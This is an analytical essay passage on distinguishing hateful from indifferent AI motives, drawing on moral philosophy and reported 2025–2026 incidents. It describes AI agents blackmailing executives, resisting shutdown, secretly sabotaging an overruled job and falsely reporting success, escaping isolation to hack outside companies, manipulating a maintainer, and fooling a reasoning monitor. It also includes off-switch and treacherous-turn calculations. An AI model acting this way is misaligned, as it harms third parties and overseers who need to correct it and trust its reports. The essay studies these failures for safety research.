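Quinn also divided direct agency into two kinds. In opportunistic agency, the agent benefits from the victim's presence, as a kidnapper does from a hostage. In eliminative agency, the agent would prefer the victim to be absent and harms them to remove the obstacle they present, as a burglar does when he knocks out a guard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two people who might harm someone else to save themselves. One is trying to escape a fire and finds an innocent person blocking the way out. The other is facing a hired killer and could grab someone as a shield. The person escaping the fire would be better off if nobody had been in the way, while the person facing the killer would be shot without someone to grab.

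A sadistic AI needs people to torment, much as someone using a human shield needs a person to hide behind. An AI that cut off a town's power to use the electricity itself would do just as well if the town were empty, and probably better, since nobody would try to reconnect the lines. An AI that killed engineers because they could shut it down would have preferred a world without those engineers.

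Some indifferent AIs are exceptions because they need people. The blackmailing AI needs the residents as hostages, and an indifferent AI might also need workers or research subjects. An AI that uses a human body as material also benefits from the person's presence, but the same elements from a rock would serve it equally well if they took no more effort to collect.

Among hateful AIs, one that wants to eliminate people is an exception because, like an indifferent AI that finds people in its way, it would rather they had never existed. But if somebody changed the locks so that the engineers could no longer reach the off switch, the hateful AI would still want them dead, whereas an indifferent AI that only wanted to avoid being shut down would lose interest in them.

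The same act can be both eliminative and opportunistic. An AI might kill the engineers to protect itself, which is eliminative, and then broadcast their deaths to frighten everyone else, which is opportunistic. Walen (2017), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Non-Combatants*, discusses how Seth Lazar uses such mixed cases to argue that intentionally killing civilians is usually worse than intentionally killing soldiers.

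### Four tests

An observer may be unable to tell from a single act why someone did it. In one of McMahan's examples, a man asks his wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. In one version, the man only wants the windows closed and ignores a one-in-a-million risk. In the other, he wants his inheritance and hopes for lightning. A neighbour across the street would see the same thing in both versions. To tell them apart, the neighbour would need to know what the man would have done if, for example, the gardener had offered to go instead.

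In *Intention and Genocide*, Kamm (2025) describes a general test for whether a harm was intended. Suppose the agent learned that the act would not cause the harm. If this would give the agent some reason to drop the act, or to switch to a different one that did cause the harm, the harm was intended. If it would make no difference, the harm was only foreseen. The test separates side effects from intended harms, but it doesn't show whether an intended harm was an aim or a means. Four more specific questions help to separate those as well.

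The first test is whether the AI would still do the harm if it gained nothing from it. Suppose the government hands over the computing centre and the AI has all the electricity it can use. If it still keeps the town dark, even though it has to guard the substation against repair crews, the harm looks like an aim. But it may only be keeping its threats believable, as may the AI that punishes the engineers who tried to shut it down.

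The next test is whether the AI would take an equally good route that harmed nobody. Suppose an idle dam could supply the same electricity for the same effort. A sadistic AI would still prefer to take the town's supply. An indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer either source, so it might choose the town's by chance. A series of choices is therefore more informative than a single one. Kamm suggests looking for a run of military decisions in which commanders chose more destructive options that were no more effective. An indifferent AI choosing at random between two equally good routes would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the harmful one ten times in a row. But an indifferent AI could also produce such a run through a habit unrelated to harm, such as always taking the first option on its list.

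One way to tell a hateful AI from an indifferent one is to check whether the harm follows the location of resources or the identity of the victims. If the AI wants only electricity, the blackouts should follow the power lines that serve its computers. A family in a cabin with its own wood stove would be safe, because it has nothing the AI wants. If the AI also sent a drone to destroy the stove, its need for electricity would not explain the attack. This test is less useful in cities, where people, power and computers are all in the same place.

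A final test is whether the AI stops when its victims yield, and whether it stops when they leave. These are separate questions because yielding and leaving work against different motives.

| Why the AI cuts the power | If the town gives in | If the residents try to leave |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the electricity | The power stays off | It lets them go |
| It wants a concession from the government | The power can come back on | It may stop them, because it needs hostages |
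| It fears engineers who live there | It stops only if it can trust them | It may pursue the engineers and ignore everyone else |
| It wants people to suffer | The power stays off | It stops them or follows them |
| It wants people gone from the world | The power stays off | It follows them |

An AI that takes a freezing town's electricity for its own use may ignore the residents' surrender because it gains nothing from one, even if this seems cruel. The residents could protect themselves by moving somewhere warmer, but not by pleading. An AI that was blackmailing the government might block the roads out of town to increase the pressure, which would look like sadism. Observers might not be able to tell blackmail from sadism until the government had paid, when a blackmailer would have a reason to stop.

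### Where the tests mislead

Targeting particular people is weak evidence of hatred because an indifferent AI may also have good reason to single them out. It might, for example, kill the twelve people who knew how to shut it down and leave their families unharmed. Killing a retired engineer who no longer had access to anything would be stronger evidence of hatred, unless the AI wasn't sure that she was harmless.

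A useful side effect can also be mistaken for something intended. In one of Kamm's examples, commanders bomb a military plant only because the local people will be too busy grieving for their dead to rebuild it quickly. The commanders would call off the raid if nobody were going to die, so the basic test counts the deaths as intended. Kamm disagrees, and would ask what the commanders would do if the bombs destroyed the plant but happened to kill nobody. If they would not then kill the civilians by some easy, safe and undetectable method, in her view they never intended the deaths.

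An indifferent AI probably would take that extra step. Kamm's commanders might hold back because they object to killing civilians, but the AI has no such objection. If it took the town's electricity and found that freezing residents were too weak to repair the lines, it might also break their heaters when the weather turned mild, to keep them weak. So an AI can take extra steps to hurt people without valuing the harm itself.

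The opposite mistake is to take a hateful AI for an indifferent one. A hateful AI may need to gain power before it can do what it wants, and in doing so it would harm bystanders for the same reasons as any other AI. It might cut off the town only to get the electricity, and plan to deal with the residents later. Kamm gives a human case in which someone hates a whole group but is intent on killing one member and doesn't want to be distracted by the others. The others' deaths are a side effect, but his hatred helps explain them, because he would take care to avoid killing them if he didn't hate them.

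A hateful AI might also choose harmless methods while people could still stop it. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines a surgeon who refuses to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. He later admits that he would have had few qualms about doing it if he had been alone, but a senior colleague was present and he wanted a promotion. The tests of what an agent would do in other circumstances therefore have to include cases where nobody is watching.

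People are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to research by Joshua Knobe described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone saves a rare wildflower by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. Many people may feel that he intended the death, even if they would call it a side effect had he been saving five lives. People who lost relatives in the blackout would disapprove strongly, so they might see malice in an AI that was only trying to get electricity.

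### How much one observation should count

The tests rarely show for certain which motive an AI has, but their results can make one motive more or less likely. How much more or less depends on how often each kind of AI would behave as observed. The figures in this example are invented.

Imagine 10,000 AIs, of which 9,500 are indifferent and 500 are hateful. Before any evidence, the chance that a given AI is hateful is 5 percent. Suppose that 80 percent of each kind seize computers when they can. Suppose also that 1 percent of the indifferent AIs and 30 percent of the hateful ones cause harm at some loss to themselves and for no gain, and that 5 percent of the indifferent AIs and 50 percent of the hateful ones use hostile words.

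| What an observer sees | Indifferent AIs that do it | Hateful AIs that do it | Chance that such an AI is hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seizes computers | 7,600 | 400 | 5% |
| It does costly harm for no gain | 95 | 150 | 61% |
| It uses hostile words | 475 | 250 | 34% |

Hateful and indifferent AIs seize computers equally often, so a seizure is not evidence of motive, even if it is alarming. Hateful AIs use hostile words more often than they use resources to do harm for no gain, but hostile words are weaker evidence of hatred. A hateful AI is ten times as likely as an indifferent one to use hostile words, and thirty times as likely to do such harm. An AI that uses hostile words is still more likely to be indifferent than hateful, because indifferent AIs were so much more common to begin with.

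The 61 percent estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 1 percent of indifferent AIs would appear to cause pointless harm. If observers often missed what an AI gained by causing harm, such as a reputation for carrying out threats, that share might be 5 percent, and the chance of hatred would fall to 24 percent. Laboratory games in which players can pay to hurt one another may give a better estimate of the share than guesswork, at least for the AIs that take part.

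If an observer saw both costly harm and hostile words, counting each at full strength would put the chance of hatred at 94 percent. That figure would be right only if, among AIs of the same kind, those that did costly harm were no more likely than the others to use hostile words. If every AI that did such harm also used hostile words, the words would add no evidence and the chance would stay at 61 percent.

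Good behaviour is much weaker evidence than bad behaviour in this example. If an AI passed up an opportunity to do harm at a loss to itself and for no gain, the chance that it was hateful would fall only from 5 percent to about 3.6 percent, because 70 percent of hateful AIs would also have held back.

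## Early warning signs of an indifferent AI

The likely early signs of an indifferent AI are steps towards a goal that go further than anyone allowed. The AI might collect resources or access its task doesn't call for, resist shutdown, score well without doing the work, or deceive people when the truth would get in its way. It might also ignore the effects on bystanders. Cruelty is the wrong sign to look for, because an indifferent AI would act without hostility and have no reason to do harm that gained it nothing.

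A hateful AI might do the same things while it was gaining power. But the tests of motive in the last section suggest that the harm an indifferent AI does should rise and fall with how much the AI gains from it. We can apply this idea to real systems by looking at incidents from 2025 and 2026.

### Why almost any goal favours power and survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It would play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to get more, if necessary by breaking into other people's machines. It doesn't need to fear death or be greedy to do either. Omohundro expected any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system to have such tendencies unless its designers took care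 to counteract them.

Nick Bostrom developed this argument, which he called instrumental convergence, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that we can predict them without knowing the final goal. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

Suppose an AI has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 20 percent chance that someone will shut it down first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Disabling the off switch would raise that to 90 percent, a gain of 18 points whether the task was to cure a disease or to count grains of sand.

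An AI gains nothing by tampering with its off switch if it also cares enough about obeying the people who can shut it down, or if they would probably catch it. So most goals give an AI some reason to seek power and survival, but it won't necessarily act on that reason. The argument also implies that survival has no value to the AI once its work is finished or hopeless.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

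In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. The researchers placed models from several developers in fictional companies as agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. In one scenario, the model had learned something compromising about the private life of an executive who was about to wipe it.

According to VentureBeat, leading models blackmailed a company executive in 65 to 96 percent of runs when their goals conflicted with the company's and they faced replacement. Fortune (2025) described a more extreme scenario in which the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most were willing to do so under the same two pressures. Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived".

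One model, GPT-4.5, wrote in its reasoning that it had to act at once to stop the wipe and that its best move was to use Kyle's personal situation. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that a court would treat such reasoning from a human as proof of intent. LawAI thought the behaviour was best explained by the threat of replacement and the incentives this gives a goal-seeking system. On that reading, the model blackmailed Kyle because he could stop the wipe.

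These rates come from models under both pressures, so they don't show how the same models would treat an executive who posed no threat to them. The models may also have been playing a part. They were trained on many stories in which a man with a secret is about to destroy an AI, and it's easy to guess what the AI in such a story will do next.

### Deception without indifference

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It tested for other failures in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini had objected that this would stop the model from withdrawing its consent, but the project lead had overruled it.

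In one run, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would restart it. It secretly altered the job so that the procedure had no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. When the project lead questioned it closely, it admitted what it had done. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs.

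Gemini deceived people when deception was useful, as we would expect of an indifferent AI, but its stated motive was concern for the model in the experiment. Deception is therefore a sign that an AI's goals conflict with its operators' wishes, and those goals may include concern for someone.

Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against ranking models by the results. Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to show whether its behavior differed when it mentioned a test.

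Another scenario tested how a model treats third parties. A founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would get back. The model left a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder out of its reply to an investor, and later removed the payment from a company record at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. In another run, it told the investors not to rely on the founder's figures, even though he had ordered it to stop acting. The same model may disregard third parties in one run and protect them in another, which is hard to reconcile with settled indifference.

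### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

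In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt is the Redwood Research scientist who estimated how many people a takeover would kill.

About 30 to 40 percent of the targets in ExploitGym cannot be broken into using the specified weakness. Agents given these targets looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed the scorer, the program that marked their work, would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

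The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
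| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' motives did not include hostility to Hugging Face or its users. Their interest in the company also followed what they thought it could give them. Hundreds switched to the attack after one of them found a way to extract data. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. The decline in activity is weaker evidence because many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably shut down by something outside the group.

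The agents were also wrong about OpenAI's scorer. It did not read transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed would have seen hundreds of them attack a company for no gain, and might have suspected malice. Observers therefore have to judge whether harm was useful by what the AI believed at the time.

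### Agents that gave up their own runs

The Hugging Face transcripts also show how some agents treated their own survival. They volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent with plenty of computing budget left hesitated, then agreed because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but apparently went ahead after a second agent pressed it to keep its promise.

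Omohundro's argument allows for an agent to stop when it expects to fail, since it loses little by stopping, but doesn't explain why the agent would help strangers before it stops. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often expressed a wish to help their peers, and one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases. These agents may have cared more about one another's scores than about the people whose systems they entered.

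The agents sometimes considered those people. One refused to join because it saw the attack as malicious. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen access. A third proposed to the group that it email a researcher to ask for data, but another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). Such scruples rarely changed what agents did. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

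The agents behaved this way partly because the test asked them to hack and many of the tasks had no honest solution. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and worried that it had described the agents too charitably. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

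By 13 July the agents had also gained administrator access to a software repository inside OpenAI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said in November that they had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. This is close to what Omohundro predicted for the chess robot, although the investigators didn't know what, if anything, the agents had done with their administrator access.

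### A software maintainer under pressure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem on 28 July 2026. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

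Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, misbehaving in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the 19 are not independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

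The agent pressured someone useful to its task, the maintainer who could approve the code. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task and that its deception was a by-product. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). In stories, a genie may grant a wish in a way the person never wanted, without bearing them a grudge.

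AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, allowed internet access and given no specific instruction against manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed the people it contacted were fictional.

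A case outside testing is harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, after he rejected its code. They say the aim was to coerce him into reversing his decision, which would make the attack a means to an end. But people also write personal attacks out of resentment, and an agent trained on human writing might copy that behavior. If he had accepted the code and the agent had kept attacking him, coercion would be a poor explanation.

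### Victims the AI says are imaginary

Anthropic (2026) went further than AISI in testing whether a model's beliefs about its victims affected its actions. It examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it tried to find money for a phone number it needed to register an email address. The model wrote repeatedly that everything around it was a simulation.

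Anthropic first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence about whether the systems were real. When that evidence was stronger, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and to a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

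An entirely indifferent AI would not need to believe that its victims were imaginary, and proof that they were real would stop it only if it feared the consequences. Mythos 5 did stop, so something in it weighed against harming real people or breaking rules, although a convenient doubt about whether the victims were real had been enough to overcome it.

The other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was permitted, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its targets were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

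Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise. It also built an artificial version of the Mythos 5 incident. In that version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

### Harm to people with no part in the task

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and pressured the software maintainer were trying to get something from them, but other victims had nothing to do with the task. OpenAI's agents left notes for each other on at least ten outside websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The agents needed pages they could edit, and seem to have treated the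 owners much as people putting up a poster treat the owner of the wall. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, did something similar on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form as a witness who recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives. Anthropic had told the model never to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

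A false witness could waste an investigation's time or put suspicion on an innocent person, but nothing suggests that either was the model's goal. It had a form to fill in and gave plausible answers. It may not have taken the consequences into account, in which case carelessness explains the tip as well as indifference does, though the difference would matter little to the people affected.

Some harmful acts have no apparent use to the AI. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent whose working memory had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. A fault in training seems at least as likely as hatred here, although a harmful act with no apparent gain would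 normally be evidence of hatred.

On 16 October, US government agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", which Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes as significant uninstructed actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight. The term leaves out motive, so it covers an attack by a hateful agent as well as one by an indifferent agent that wanted a better score. Counts of these incidents can therefore show that control is failing without showing whether the AI is hateful or indifferent.

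### An AI with a reason to wait

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn". In this scenario, an AI behaves well while it is weak because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Its good behaviour earns it trust and access. Once it is strong enough that people can't stop it, it acts on its real goals without warning.

Let p be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, r the chance that it keeps its goals and its access until it is strong, and P its chance of success then. If a failed attempt would ruin its prospects, it does better to wait whenever

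r × P > p

Suppose p is 1 percent, r is 50 percent and P is 90 percent. Waiting gives the AI a 45 percent chance of success, against 1 percent if it acts at once. This calculation is the same for a hateful AI and an indifferent one. But by waiting, a hateful AI also gives up the chance to enjoy hurting people in the meantime, while an indifferent one gives up only what it would gain from early misbehaviour. The indifferent AI may therefore find it easier to behave well.

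Good behaviour was weak evidence of safety in the last section's example, and it is even weaker if a dangerous AI is patient. If a safe AI passes every test and a dangerous but patient one passes 99 percent of the time, someone who began with a 10 percent suspicion that an AI was dangerous should lower it only to 9.9 percent after the AI passes a test.

One reply is that AI systems will probably misbehave before they become good at hiding it, and the incidents of 2026 support this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but rarely thought about deceiving humans. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agent faked records of what it had done, but the agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which investigators could read. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

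Today's systems may also have little to gain by waiting. Many agents run for only hours or days, and developers replace models often, so r may be very small. If r were 1 percent in the example, waiting would give the AI a 0.9 percent chance of success, slightly lower than if it acted at once. An AI could then have a reason to show its intentions early even if it could hide them.

But people can only learn of concealment when it fails. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later systems hide better, the number of detected incidents could fall while the danger grows.

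Recent improvements are hard to interpret for the same reason. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, compared with 25 percent for a Mythos model. Better training could explain the drop, and Anthropic has some evidence that added alignment training reduces the biased reasoning it found in Mythos 5. But newer models might also be better at recognising tests. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is little evidence of how they would treat people they believed to be real.

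An AI may also escape notice without meaning to. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic also found weak signs in the model's internal activity that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. If examining internal activity became reliable, it could reveal a patient AI's intentions before the AI did anything wrong.

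## Early warning signs of a hateful AI

The clearest early sign of a hateful AI would be that it harms people when it gains nothing by doing so. Most early misbehaviour helps an AI get something, so an observer has to look for misbehaviour that has no such benefit.

Suppose a company's AI handles refunds, and a customer once called it a useless machine. Months later he returns a faulty £20 kettle. The AI could approve the refund in a second, but it uses an hour of computing time looking for a reason to refuse, so it is using resources to harm him for no gain. It recognises him despite his new account, which suggests a grudge. It reports him to a credit agency, a far heavier penalty than it would need to deter rude customers. It asks him for one more form every week, when refusing outright would take less work and cause him less distress. If it did all this to everyone with a foreign surname,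 it would be choosing victims by their identity.

The wasted hour could fit almost any kind of spite. The grudge suggests vengefulness, the surnames suggest spite towards a group, and the weekly forms are closest to sadism. Hatred may be hardest to notice early in an AI that simply wanted people not to exist. Such an AI might show none of these signs, because making one man miserable over a kettle would not bring it closer to that goal.

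Each sign also has an innocent or commercial explanation. For example, a company that wants to pay fewer refunds might train its AI to keep asking for forms because this makes many customers give up.

To judge whether a punishment goes beyond what deters, an observer can start from a simple model of an offender who cares only about money. The penalty deters him if

q × F > g

where q is his chance of being caught, F is the penalty and g is what he gains if he gets away with it. If a false claim brings in £20 and the AI catches half of all cheats, any penalty above £40 is enough. If it catches only one in a hundred, the penalty has to be above £2,000. A harsh penalty is therefore weak evidence of vengefulness unless the observer knows how many offenders escape. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes disproportionate punishment among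 the traits worth measuring and says researchers must distinguish it from deterrence.

### Paying to hurt someone

Economists measure spite in people by letting them pay to destroy other people's money. In an experiment published in 2001, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants win money by betting and gave some of them an unfair advantage. Participants could then give up some of their own cash to "burn" other people's. Most burned at least some, and raising the price did not deter them much. The richest participants lost the most, and many of the disadvantaged participants seemed to care whether the others deserved their money.

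Much of that burning may have come from anger at unfairness. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) designed a simpler experiment, the joy-of-destruction game, in which two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. In one version, chance also destroyed some of the money, so victims could not tell whether the other player was to blame. Players then destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions, and far less often when the victim would know. If AIs are like people in this respect, a test will find little spite unless the AI thinks it can act spitefully without being caught.

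A recent variant, *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), gave people 40 pence each, which they could spend, with nothing to gain, on cutting the bonuses of others who had done a set of tasks. The game was designed so that the main motive would be disapproval of people who had relied on an AI model for their answers and so hadn't earned the money. The same kind of game can therefore measure punishment or spite, depending on what the victim has done.

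Psychologists have tried to measure sadism in a similar way. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) let participants choose between killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and putting a hand in ice water. Those who chose to kill received live pill bugs, with names such as Muffin, to drop into a crunching machine. The machine secretly left the bugs unharmed. About a quarter of participants chose to kill the bugs themselves, and people who scored high on questionnaires about sadism chose this more often.

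The choice of bugs over toilets isn't very convincing evidence, since someone might just dislike toilets. The second experiment gave better evidence. Participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise, and when this was easy, several unpleasant personality traits predicted who would do it. When participants had to finish a dull task first, only sadism did. Having to make an effort or sacrifice deters most people who are merely callous, so harming someone despite it is a better sign of hatefulness than harm alone.

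### Similar games for language models

Researchers have run related games on language models, mostly to study punishment. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model and its partner each start with 100 points and can give the other 50, which the game doubles. The model gives its 50 and then learns that its partner gave nothing, so it has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner.

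In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watches one player divide 30 points with another. It can then cut the divider's earnings to zero, but doing so takes up to 9 of its own 10 points. *Outraged AI* concludes that models gave emotion more weight than their own losses when enforcing fairness. A model that gives up many of its points to punish a selfish player does meet the test of harming someone at a loss to itself, but many decent people would do the same.

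A small change would turn the first game into a test of spite. Suppose the partner had also given 50 points, so that both had 150. A model that still gave up 6 points to take away 30 would finish with 144 to the partner's 120, having hurt someone who had treated it well. It might still have done so only to finish ahead. That explanation would be weak if the model made the same choice when it already led 150 to 50.

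*The Pain Axis* (2026) comes closer to testing for harm without gain. It identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates text about pain from otherwise similar text. The researchers then "steered" models by adding that direction to their activity as they worked. The larger models almost never harmed the user without steering, but when steered they often chose to, far more than when the researchers added a random direction of the same strength. They did so even when offered nothing in return, and they chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one.

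*The Pain Axis* interprets the steered models' behaviour mainly as a breakdown in their avoidance of harm, because they also chose to delete their own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Without that result, they would look sadistic. General confusion seems unlikely, because one steered model answered 69 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 68.5 percent before steering. I find the choice between the two deletions harder to explain, since a model that had only stopped avoiding harm would presumably pick each about equally often. Something may have drawn it towards destruction, but not towards hurting people in particular. A test for hatred could therefore also pick up a model that is damaged rather than hateful.

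Taylor describes other experiments, by Maxime Riché, on how spite might spread. In one, Riché trains a model to be spiteful in simple games and then tests whether it is spiteful elsewhere. In another, Riché trains the model to act spitefully on behalf of a spiteful user, then tests it without such a user. The second version seems closer to how an AI might become spiteful in practice, for example by negotiating for people going through bitter divorces.

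Taylor admits that nobody can simulate a conflict between powerful AIs closely enough to confirm that such tests would predict what happens in a real one. She suggests checking whether a test at least predicts behaviour in other settings that researchers can observe, and whether its results stay much the same when the wording changes slightly.

### A model that admired AM

The best-known hostile statements by a language model in an experiment came from a study of insecure code. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the set contained 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. Nothing in the examples pointed out the flaws.

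After this training, the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans. When asked for a wish, it wrote that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It advised someone who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment because harmful behaviour appeared in areas the training did not cover.

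The model also praised AM, the torturer in Ellison's story. The news site Futurism quotes the model's admiring summary, which attributes AM's treatment of its captives to "spite and hatred". The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models in the study also named Skynet, which exterminates people, when asked about inspiring AIs from science fiction.

The model gave misaligned answers only 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, while an ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-4o mini did not show this effect unless the researchers asked it for code. Other groups found that training on bad medical or financial advice had a stronger effect, producing malicious answers 40 percent of the time.

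The control experiments are more informative than the rates. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. A teacher who shows students a security flaw is helping them, unlike a programmer who slips one into a customer's software. The models seem to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would do the latter, as well as how to write insecure code.

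The study has been through peer review twice. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and Nature Asia lists a 2026 version in *Nature* titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

### Where the hostile character comes from

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside the affected models for an explanation. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity into 2.1 million features that people can try to interpret. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, strengthened each in turn, and kept the ten that had the greatest effect on misalignment.

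One of the ten, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the team strengthened it in an ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers rarer. In some models that reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning even included a name for the role, such as "bad boy". After a model had been trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the hostility.

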